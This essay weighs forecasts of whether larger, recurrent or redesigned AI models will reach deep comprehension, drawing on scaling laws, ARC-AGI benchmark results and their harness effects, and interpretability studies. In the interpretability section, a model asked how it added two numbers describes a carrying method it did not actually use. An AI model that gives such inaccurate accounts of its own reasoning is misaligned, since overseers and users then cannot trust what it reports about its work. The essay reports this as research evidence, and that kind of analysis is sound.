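# Forecasting whether larger, recurrent or redesigned AI models will reach deep comprehension

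## The question and the terms it uses

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text by predicting the text in enormous collections of writing. They now pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, which they could not reliably do three years earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Researchers disagree about whether these models comprehend the text they handle, and about what would happen if developers made them larger, ran them in loops so that they compute for longer, or rebuilt them on another design. The forecasts at issue extend ten to thirty years from late 2026.

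A claim such as "AI will really understand things by 2046" combines three judgements. The first is whether a given route, such as training much larger models, would produce comprehension if developers followed it far enough. Experiments on existing models bear on that. The second is whether somebody will find the missing idea if no current route suffices. Experiments help much less here, so a forecaster has to rely on the history of research and on base rates, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened. The third is whether all this will happen by the stated date, since even a method that works takes money, chips and time to carry out.

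A forecast combines judgements about larger models and about new ideas. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that larger models are enough and that developers build them within twenty years. In the other 70 percent of cases, success needs a new idea, and she gives a 40 percent chance that someone finds one and it works in time. Her overall chance of success is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. If she lowers the chance for the new idea to 10 percent, the total drops to 0.37, even though her view of what larger models can do hasn't changed.

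### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes data through successive layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A "larger" model has more parameters. Each layer builds on the output of earlier ones. In an image network, for example, early layers might detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

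Most current language models use the transformer, a network design from 2017. Its central mechanism, attention, weighs how much each word in a passage matters for interpreting the others. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it uses as many layers to predict an easy next word as to predict a hard one.

Training starts with predicting the next word (or, more precisely, the next token, which is a word or a piece of one). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example "The best pet is a", after which the model assigns probabilities to "dog", "cat" and every other token in its vocabulary. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the word that actually came next and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. Loss is the average of that error over many words. For a single word it equals −ln p, where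 p is the probability the model gave to the word that followed. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that gave the right word a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on that word, while one that gave it a probability of one tenth has a loss of 2.30. Researchers measure loss on text the model has not seen, because memorised text would make the loss misleadingly low.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. Loss tends to fall in a regular way as researchers train larger and larger models. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to that trend, that gives the loss from model size, amount of data and training compute. The scaling exponent sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows, while the scaling constant shifts the whole curve without changing that rate.

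Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a large body of text. They then refine it, increasingly by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Among other things, they use reinforcement learning to improve a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that it writes out as text and reads back before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and justified every line of the verse. A reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then settled on the coffee bean, although its reasoning was untidy and described the pencil and the candle as seeming to fit well just before rejecting them.

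### Deep comprehension

In these forecasts, deep comprehension means the ability to form concepts that apply to unfamiliar cases, notice when a question makes no sense, and correct one's own beliefs about a situation.

Two of those abilities come from a complaint that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* (2022), an essay for The Economist. He and a colleague had put absurd questions to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 gave 18 hours and 33 minutes as the world record for walking across the English Channel, and toast and fruit as what fried eggs typically eat for breakfast. It bothered Hofstadter that nothing in the answers indicated that the questions were absurd, and he called the model "cluelessly clueless". He allowed that networks combining language with perception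 and physical action might eventually form flexible concepts and recognise absurd inputs. A LessWrong post, *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, documents that he later revised his low opinion of deep learning.

His test had a weakness. Slides hosted by the National Academies, citing work by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, show a prompt that instructs GPT-3 to reply "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions and includes one ordinary question with its answer. GPT-3 then replied "Nonsense" to the Channel question and to another of Hofstadter's, about moving the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, another LessWrong post, makes the same point, that the model could say it did not know but was unlikely to do so unless the prompt called for it. The correction is fair but only partial, because a prompt that warns of nonsense does part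 of the model's task for it. Most people would recognize a question about what fried eggs eat as nonsense without a warning, so deep comprehension has to include noticing nonsense without a hint. These results don't settle how models several generations newer than GPT-3 behave.

Beckmann and Queloz divide the territory more finely. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections (the Latin root of "comprehension" means seizing together) and distinguish three tiers:

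- conceptual understanding, where one internal representation unites the many appearances of a thing, such as a bridge described in different languages or shown in a photograph;
- understanding of the state of the world, where the model links concepts into facts and tracks how they change;
- principled understanding, where a compact rule replaces a heap of memorised facts.

On their reading of the evidence, language models already have some internal machinery for all three, alongside cruder shortcuts. If so, comprehension may arrive task by task, and asking for a single arrival date is slightly misleading. Others would reject this reading. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in a 2023 passage that *Beyond World Models* (2025) reprints, noted that no widely agreed scientific test separates real understanding from its appearance. He then said he believed that language models do understand the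 world to some extent. Exams alone don't provide such a test. According to *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), they work for people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of structured ways, which a good exam catches. A model might get things wrong in ways no examiner thought to look for.

Consciousness is a separate question from deep comprehension, though debates about AI often assume that being smart is the same as being conscious, as an article in Scientific American points out. Hofstadter rejected that assumption. He thought that a system with flexible concepts and the ability to recognize absurdity would still not be conscious unless it also knew itself as well as people know themselves.

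Economic usefulness is also separate from deep comprehension, but the two are more easily confused because most published forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI primarily as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. A system could meet that standard on familiar work and still fail on strange cases. Another could comprehend a great deal but change the economy slowly, because firms take time to reorganise. According to the review, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

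### Three meanings of "leap"

A model's measured score can jump, either during training or from one model size to the next. In grokking, a network that has long seemed only to memorise its training examples abruptly begins to handle unseen ones. Beckmann and Queloz recount that a researcher discovered this after going on holiday and forgetting to stop a training run. An emergent ability is one that larger models have and smaller models lack, and that could not be predicted from the smaller models' scores.

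A leap can also mean a change in how fast performance improves with compute. Suppose a chess program examines 30 possible replies at every move, so that looking one move further ahead takes 30 times the compute. A second program uses a rule of thumb to keep only the five most promising replies, so it needs only five times the compute. With 900 times the compute, the first program can look two moves further ahead and the second can look four. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), argues that brute-force search fails in virtually every serious domain, including chess, and that better heuristics drive the gains. For a language model, the equivalent is a better scaling exponent. Much real progress is more modest. The compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year, largely through many small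 improvements. An improvement that cuts compute by the same factor at every scale changes the constant but not the exponent.

Finally, a leap can be a conceptual advance, a new idea about how to build or train a system rather than more of an existing ingredient. The transformer was one, but GPT-3 was not. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)* that it "contains no major new technology" and was basically a scaled-up version of the previous year's GPT-2.

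Forecasts go wrong when they shift from one meaning of a term to another. Someone who sees a score rise sharply may infer that a laboratory has found a new idea, when it has only trained a bigger model or, in some cases, when a pass-or-fail scoring rule has made steady improvement look sudden. A sceptic who correctly says that nobody has had a fundamentally new idea since 2017 has not shown that scores will stop jumping. Pointing to the jumps, however, does not answer a sceptic who thinks that a new idea is necessary.

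### Three routes, usually mixed

A larger model has more parameters and, in practice, is also trained with more data and compute. A recurrent model feeds its internal state back through the same layers, so it computes for longer without extra parameters. A looped transformer does this by running one block of its layers several times for each word. A redesigned model replaces the transformer or changes what the network learns to predict. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and prominent critic of language models, has proposed one that learns abstract representations of the world by observation instead of predicting words.

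The lines between larger, recurrent and redesigned models are not sharp. Genewein and colleagues class recurrence as an "evolution" of present methods, alongside better memory and learning that continues after training. They reserve "paradigm shift" for completely novel architectures or training procedures, whose arrival they call near impossible to predict. By recurrence they mainly mean a way to handle very long inputs, rather than a way to work longer on one hard word. They also report a "relatively broad consensus" that current methods will not reach human-level AGI without such additions. They cite no survey, and their paper is mostly about what comes after AGI, so this is best read as an informed report from one laboratory.

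Real systems combine the routes. All major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Transformer is a news site, unconnected with the network design). Many of the largest models also use a mixture of experts, an architectural change that activates only part of the network for each word, which developers adopted so that they could keep scaling. Chain of thought resembles recurrence because the model's output goes back in as input, but the loop runs through written words instead of the internal state. So when a new model does better than the last one, the improvement is rarely clear evidence for any single route. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from refinement after the initial training and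 from extra compute at the time of use, and less from size alone.

### Whether the trend continues, and where it leads

Sarma and colleagues identify two questions in what they regard as the central disagreement about AGI. One is whether scaling laws will keep delivering gains at the largest levels of compute. The other is whether the capabilities that scaling produces will ever be enough for general intelligence.

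People who say yes to both point out that scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude and that nobody has given a principled reason why they should fail at any particular size. They expect synthetic data to make up for shortages of human text, and they take large models' broad abilities as a sign that the models are learning something general. Some opponents think a few targeted innovations would be enough. Others hold that current systems lack causal reasoning and an internal model of the world, and that fluent language doesn't prove understanding.

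The review groups all the opponents under "plateau and insufficiency", which blurs a distinction that matters for forecasting. A trend toward deep comprehension might stop because usable text runs out, in which case more data or more efficient training would be enough to revive it. Or the loss might keep falling for decades while the models stay brittle on unfamiliar cases, in which case no amount of data would help and a conceptual advance would be needed.

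Both camps expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so higher scores alone would not decide between them. Sarma and colleagues would look at whether training runs costing $10 billion or more also bring improvement on really new tasks, causal inference and long problems with many steps. They concede that nobody knows how to design tests that distinguish real generalisation from sophisticated interpolation between familiar examples. Their review is more useful as a description of the dispute than as evidence for either side, because language models drafted most of its prose, which the researchers then checked and revised, and it does not claim to be a systematic survey of the literature.

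It also records a harsher version of the sceptical view, that current systems can neither reach general intelligence nor invent an architecture that would. Many forecasts that general intelligence will arrive soon assume that AI will speed up AI research. If the harsher view is correct, AI could not help with the step that matters, inventing the new architecture, and a forecaster who doubts that larger models suffice should also think it less likely that somebody will find the missing idea in time.

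## How one could tell that a system comprehends

Suppose one forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that AI will comprehend things by 2046, and another gives 20 percent. They may disagree about the technology, or they may expect the same machines but define comprehension differently. Nobody can score their forecasts unless the two have agreed beforehand on an observation that would settle the question.

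The definition of deep comprehension narrows the choice of test but doesn't settle it. The phrase "concepts that apply to unfamiliar cases" doesn't specify how unfamiliar the cases must be, how many the system must get right, or whether it should pass if it gets them right for a bad reason. Most researchers have tested behaviour by setting problems and counting correct answers. Some now also examine the mechanism that produces the answers.

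### Sentences and videos

The Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed in the early 2010s, consists of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. One is, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." A program has to identify what is too big. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so Levesque and his colleagues expected that a program would need some knowledge of objects and containers to get both right.

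Researchers largely solved the challenge in less than a decade. In 2019 they trained a language model on tens of thousands of similar problems, and it then solved about 90 percent of the original ones. Few people concluded that it had common sense. Some of the items could also be solved by word association. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a system can choose the roof without understanding the scene. Hofstadter's trick questions, by contrast, understated GPT-3's abilities, since a different prompt turned many of its failures into successes.

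In a 2014 essay for The New Yorker, the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed a much broader test, in which a program would watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it, such as why a character acted as she did. Memorised sentences would help little with a new video. But the proposal had no fixed set of videos and no pass mark, so a bet made on it in 2014 would now be hard to settle. Models that accept video can already answer questions about many clips, which is enough to pass if "any" is read loosely. A strict reading would fail a program that was confused by a single video, even though films confuse people too.

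### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

The ARC-AGI tests are easier to bet on, because they have definite scores and the organisers keep the problems used for scoring private. François Chollet created the first version in 2019, while he was a researcher at Google. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second, such as filling each enclosed shape with a colour. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

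Memorising answers doesn't help much, because each task has its own rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the tests, also reports leading scores only on tasks it keeps private or semi-private, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains. People find the tasks easy. Two testers scored 97 and 98 percent on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and between them they solved every one. ARC-AGI-2 has more complex rules, but its designers kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved without training.

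AI systems took longer. The winning entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24.03 percent, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, although entrants had limited computing resources. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

The survey lists some much smaller systems with middling scores on ARC-AGI-1. A recursive model with only 7 million parameters scored 45 percent, and a program with 76,000 parameters reached 20 to 34 percent using a method based on data compression. It would be odd to credit a network of 76,000 parameters with a broad grasp of anything. A middling score therefore shows some skill at finding short rules in grids, but we would need more evidence to call that comprehension.

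### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the still pictures with games. At each turn the player sees one or more grids of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of available actions, such as moving or clicking on a cell. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the actions do or what completes a level. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, whose behaviour the player has to discover by experiment. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, describes them as a test of whether an agent can explore, build a model that predicts what will happen next, choose its own goals and plan.

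Players get credit only for levels they complete, and they lose some of it if they take more actions than the human baseline. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, from a pool of about 500 members of the public. Later levels count for more.

This scoring rule makes "the human score" ambiguous. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. Both can be true, because the first figure reflects whether people can solve the games at all, while the second reflects how completely and efficiently a typical tester played. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, so its estimate needs an independent check. Forecasters who predict that AI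 will "match humans" on this test should still state which figure they mean.

At launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported a score of 0.26 percent for frontier AI. After a rescoring in April, Claude Opus 4.6, the best model available at launch, had a score of 0.50 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent on 24 July. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

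The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. In Astra's case these preserve its private reasoning from one request to the next and condense the history when it grows too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

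| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness discarded the reasoning of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

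The score with memory seems the better guide to comprehension. The adapter lets the model keep its own thoughts between moves but tells it nothing about the games. A person who lost her train of thought after every move would also seem to understand little. ARC Prize reasonably answers that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with nothing but its own notes. That is a fair requirement for AGI, but it partly tests how well a system takes notes.

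The news site TNW went further in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. It pointed out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points, and that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9 percent for Astra against 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed the two set-ups. The correction is right, but the headline is too strong, because most of the improvement has to come from the model. In the Standard harness alone, the score rose from Sol's 7.8 percent to Astra's 62.7. Sol reached only 38.3 percent with memory features much like those Astra had when it scored 99.9, though Sol's score was on the public games rather than the semi-private ones.

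Some of Astra's behaviour also seems to fit the definition of deep comprehension. It wrote compact notes on where objects were and how they interacted. In another set-up, where it could write and run code, it built a program for the maze game that compared its predictions with what it then observed. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that it can form concepts for unfamiliar cases and correct its beliefs about a situation.

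ARC-AGI-3 is a weaker test of the remaining ability, noticing when a question makes no sense, because every game has a solution. The rules are also fixed and closed, which ARC Prize lists as a limit on what the result means. Hidden games protect against memorised answers but not against practice on the same kind of game, which is roughly how models came to solve the Winograd schemas. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* noted that Anthropic hadn't explained the July gain, and named targeted training as a plausible cause.

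Later results come from a much harsher setting, a Kaggle competition in which a program must play hidden games offline, on one graphics chip, within nine hours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports an official score of 16.53 there, which can't be compared with Astra's because the competition adds up its scores differently. The paper argues that perception, rather than planning, decides how well a system does. If so, the harness matters for another reason. The rules leave open whether a model receives raw images, grids of symbols or ready-made summaries of the objects, and a model given summaries has less to perceive for itself.

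### Good scores and shallow concepts

People who can define a concept can usually use it, and exams rely on this. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, tested whether the same holds for language models. The researchers had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, then classify examples of each concept, write new ones and edit existing ones. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 percent of the time but often failed to apply what they had just defined.

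Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, retell a case from Mancoridis and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Given a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It then correctly said that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that such a model only appears to understand, and compare this appearance to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built for Catherine the Great. Queloz and Beckmann think this too harsh, because the model could explain the rule and spot the error, so it evidently had some grasp of rhyme that it failed to use when writing.

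It is uncertain how far this holds for the models of 2026, since the experiment tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Queloz and Beckmann maintain that current models still coordinate their partial abilities less reliably than people do, but the two studies they cite are also from 2024 and 2025. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest otherwise. ARC Prize observed that once a frontier model has grasped how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people. But those are grid games, and rhyme may be different. Running the same 32 concepts on Astra or Claude Opus 5 could settle the matter cheaply.

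A score can also mislead when the model never had the right concept. In a study that Queloz and Beckmann describe, researchers trained GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were favourable, and it did so reliably. But the model was using actors' names that happened to go with good or bad reviews in the training data. When the researchers replaced a name with that of an actor who had the opposite association, the verdict often flipped.

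Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. A film-review test that rewards knowing actors' names lacks it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, applies the idea to AI benchmarks and lists several ways a score can misrepresent a model's ability. Training data may contain the test questions, the answer key may be wrong, and the choice of metric can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. Changing the names in an arithmetic problem can also shift a model's results.

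One remedy is to combine many tests. Psychologists do this with latent factor models, which treat each score as a hidden ability multiplied by how strongly the test depends on it, plus some error:

score = (weight of the ability in this test × ability) + error

One can then estimate the ability from many scores. Kearns finds that this method goes wrong when applied to language models, because the "ability" it extracts is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. If someone predicts that larger models will comprehend, and the judges use an average over many benchmarks, they may measure little more than size.

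In Kearns's own model, size affects ability, and ability affects the scores, with some measurement error. On a large set of public results, the model fitted better than the psychologists' method and predicted unseen tests better than the scaling-law method. It can help to show which tests measure the same thing, but not that this thing is comprehension, because a shortcut that works on all the tests would look just like an ability that all of them measure.

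### Looking inside the model

Queloz and Beckmann would judge a model partly by its internal mechanisms. They start with a doctor who has an unusual case and a diagnosis suggested by a model. She can't tell from the model's 95 percent score on a medical benchmark whether to trust it this time. She could check its record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what the disease is, which she doesn't yet know. She needs to know whether the model's answer reflects how the disease's causes and symptoms are related.

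Some philosophers and computer scientists object that a language model only does statistics, so the word "understanding" doesn't apply to it. Queloz and Beckmann reply that a doctor using the model still has to tell statistics that follow the structure of the disease from statistics that don't, and that this is the old distinction between understanding and mere statistics under a new name. Their reply doesn't prove that "understanding" is the right word, but the choice of word hardly matters for a forecast, provided both sides can agree on which processes count.

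According to Queloz and Beckmann, a model's answer usually comes from many mechanisms working in parallel, some reliable and some crude, which they call polyphony. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92 while another works out that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. Neither is a good method of addition on its own, so finding a crude shortcut inside a model doesn't prove that the whole procedure is crude. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the one, which it hadn't used.

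What they look for is "sound circuitry", meaning internal parts that mirror the relevant structure of a subject and use it to reach the answer. They hold that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if it meets four conditions:

- it contains such circuitry;
- the case activates the circuitry;
- the model applies it to the case correctly;
- the circuitry controls the answer, and less reliable mechanisms don't outvote it.

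Researchers can sometimes check whether a concept helped produce a model's answer. In one experiment, they described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver results to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and had it suggest another symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, which make sense to ask about if one suspects preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. The researchers traced the model's internal features and found that the symptoms activated a feature for preeclampsia, which in turn activated features for its other symptoms. When they suppressed the preeclampsia feature, the model's leading suggestion became decreased appetite, a sign of bile-duct problems, an alternative diagnosis that the model also represented internally. This shows that the concept of preeclampsia helped produce the original answer.

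A mechanism that covers many kinds of cases would justify broader trust. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 units for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find which month comes eight months after June, it computes 8 + 6 = 14 and converts 14 to February.

Queloz and Beckmann call the accuracy and generality of such circuitry the depth of a model's understanding. The model's hold is how reliably it uses that circuitry. A model with shallow understanding and a model with deep understanding but a weak hold may both get patchy results. The first needs more or better initial training, while refinement after training or more time to compute may be enough for the second. In a study of models that balance parentheses, researchers raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 percent only by amplifying reliable mechanisms the models already had. A forecaster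 who mistakes a weak hold for a lack of depth will be too pessimistic about current designs.

The approach has serious problems as a way to settle a bet, though. Almost all of the evidence comes from models far smaller than today's best, which are too complex for anyone to reverse-engineer completely. Even the trace of the preeclampsia answer only approximates the computation. Soundness also comes in degrees, so somebody has to choose a threshold.

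Researchers can show that a model has a good mechanism, but they can hardly show that it has none, because a model that doesn't use a known circuit may be using another. When one group searched GPT-2 twenty times for the circuit behind a task, it found several circuits with little overlap, each sufficient by itself. So a single careful study could resolve a forecast that depends on internal mechanisms as "yes", but it might never be possible to resolve one as "no".

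### One model, three verdicts

One could use a real model to judge a hypothetical forecast that a language model would comprehend the street layout of Manhattan. Queloz and Beckmann recount how Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a small transformer on taxi routes to predict the next turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far.

If the forecast requires a high score, it comes true, because the model produced legal turns nearly all the time.

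If comprehension requires success on unfamiliar cases, the taxi-route model fails. When Vafa and colleagues forced the taxi to turn away from its destination three quarters of the time, the model's performance fell sharply. Some of its routes also implied streets that couldn't exist, such as one labelled north-west that ran east. They concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the true map.

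If comprehension depends on mechanism, the model comprehends on ordinary trips but not on detours. Beckmann, Queloz and their colleague André Freitas later recovered a faithful map of Manhattan from the model's internal activity. On trips like those in training, the model located itself on this map correctly. On detours, or when the destination was twice as far away as in training, the signal for its position was too weak, and the signal for a wrong intersection could override it. In their terms, the map was present and active, but the model misapplied it. A single "yes" or "no" can't describe this result. The finding also comes from the people who proposed the criterion, so another team ought to repeat the work.

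Everyone in this example agrees on what the taxi model did. Whether it has deep comprehension as defined here should be judged by the test on unfamiliar cases, since handling such cases is part of the definition. The internal map helps to explain the failure and suggests that it would be easier to repair than Vafa and colleagues thought. Looking inside the film-review model instead lowers one's opinion of it, and a test with swapped names would have revealed the same weakness on its own.

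### Moving the goalposts

People who expect fast progress complain that critics change the standard whenever a machine meets it, and they have a point. Winograd schemas counted as a test of common sense until a model solved them. ARC-AGI has gone through three versions in seven years, and its designers describe the gap they measure as a moving target by definition. Revising the test this way is sensible in a research programme, but it can't settle a forecast, because no system will ever comprehend if comprehension is defined as whatever the latest test shows to be missing.

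The dispute resumed over Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. ARC Prize, whose test Astra had almost completed, declined to call the model AGI.

In this case the critics had not changed their standard. When ARC Prize launched the games, the best models scored below 1 percent, and ARC Prize said at the time that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It is also fair to replace a test after finding that word association can solve part of it, because the test would have had that flaw even if no machine had ever passed.

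Critics move the goalposts when they say only after a success that the test never counted, or when they adopt a standard that most people would fail. ARC Prize avoided this on one point. It had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even on games it could solve. When Astra needed fewer, ARC Prize published the result and called it a milestone. Optimists can shift the standard too, for example by comparing a score from the more favourable harness with a rival's score from the other one.

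A forecast for 2046 can't rest on any test that exists in 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to 99.9 percent in less than six months, though the last step needed the more generous harness. Agreeing on a testing procedure would be safer. Judges could write new problems after the developers have finished the model, include some nonsensical ones without saying so, and give the same problems to ordinary people. The forecasters would have to decide now which memory features the model may have, because the harness that preserved Astra's reasoning and condensed long histories raised its best score by 37 points. They would also have to agree on whether the model may use tools and who appoints the judges.

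## What larger models gain, and which gains can be foreseen

Forecasters who have agreed on a test still have to estimate how a much larger model would do on it. Researchers can predict a larger model's loss, its average error at next-word prediction, fairly well before training it. They are much worse at predicting which tasks it will be able to do. Since deep comprehension is seen in how a model performs on tasks, they can't infer it from the loss.

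### A formula for the loss

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They fitted one formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The loss has three parts:

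- E is what would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7, with scaling exponents α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

To test their results, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives about 1.94 nats (1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, with each term rounded). With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, it gives about 1.81 (1.69 + 0.04 + 0.09, also rounded). Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the larger model would need 100 times the compute.

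Using 100 times the compute lowers the loss by 0.12 nats, which raises the probability the model gives to the correct token, averaged geometrically, from about 14 to 16 percent. Small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about the same compute as Chinchilla, but had 280 billion parameters and trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.99, just 0.06 worse than Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where it scored more than 7 percentage points higher.

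Gopher had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters and text at the same rate, and their results imply a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers now often train small models on far more text than that, because small models are cheaper to run.

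The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They found, and Hoffmann's team later confirmed, that the original fitting program had stopped before reaching the best constants. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the data term by about 13 percent. The new constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these, the losses in the two worked examples become about 1.97 and 1.89, so the gain from 100 times the compute falls from 0.12 nats to 0.09.

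The advice to train on 20 tokens per parameter still holds, and it fits the corrected formula better than the original, whose constants implied about 70. The general pattern is therefore reliable, though the constants are uncertain at the second decimal place.

For long-range forecasts, the exponents matter more than any single loss. If a developer divides compute C optimally between parameters and text, the part of the loss above E shrinks in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Halving that part takes about 90 times the compute with the published constants and about 50 times with the corrected ones. Each further halving multiplies the required compute by the same factor but removes only half as many nats as the one before.

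### What the floor says about comprehension

Hoffmann and colleagues equate E with the "entropy of natural text", the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal predictor. For example, someone who knew everything about pets and English still couldn't be sure whether the next word after "The best pet is a" would be "dog" or "cat".

E limits how well a model can guess text, though it is sometimes mistaken for a limit on what models can understand. Its value depends on the text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the same formula to several collections and obtained values from about 1.37 for Cosmopedia (machine-written textbooks and stories) to 2.40 for RedPajama (mostly web pages). E is higher for web pages because they are harder to guess, even though they are no harder to understand than textbooks.

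A loss close to E does not show that a model comprehends nearly everything either. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy or arbitrary. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on noticing that a question makes no sense, and a better model raises the probability of the right token there from 0.1 to 0.9. Its loss on that token falls by 2.2 nats, which lowers the average loss by 0.0002. The standard error of Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of E is 0.03, more than a hundred times as large, so nobody could tell from the loss whether a model had learned to recognise such questions.

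### Running out of text

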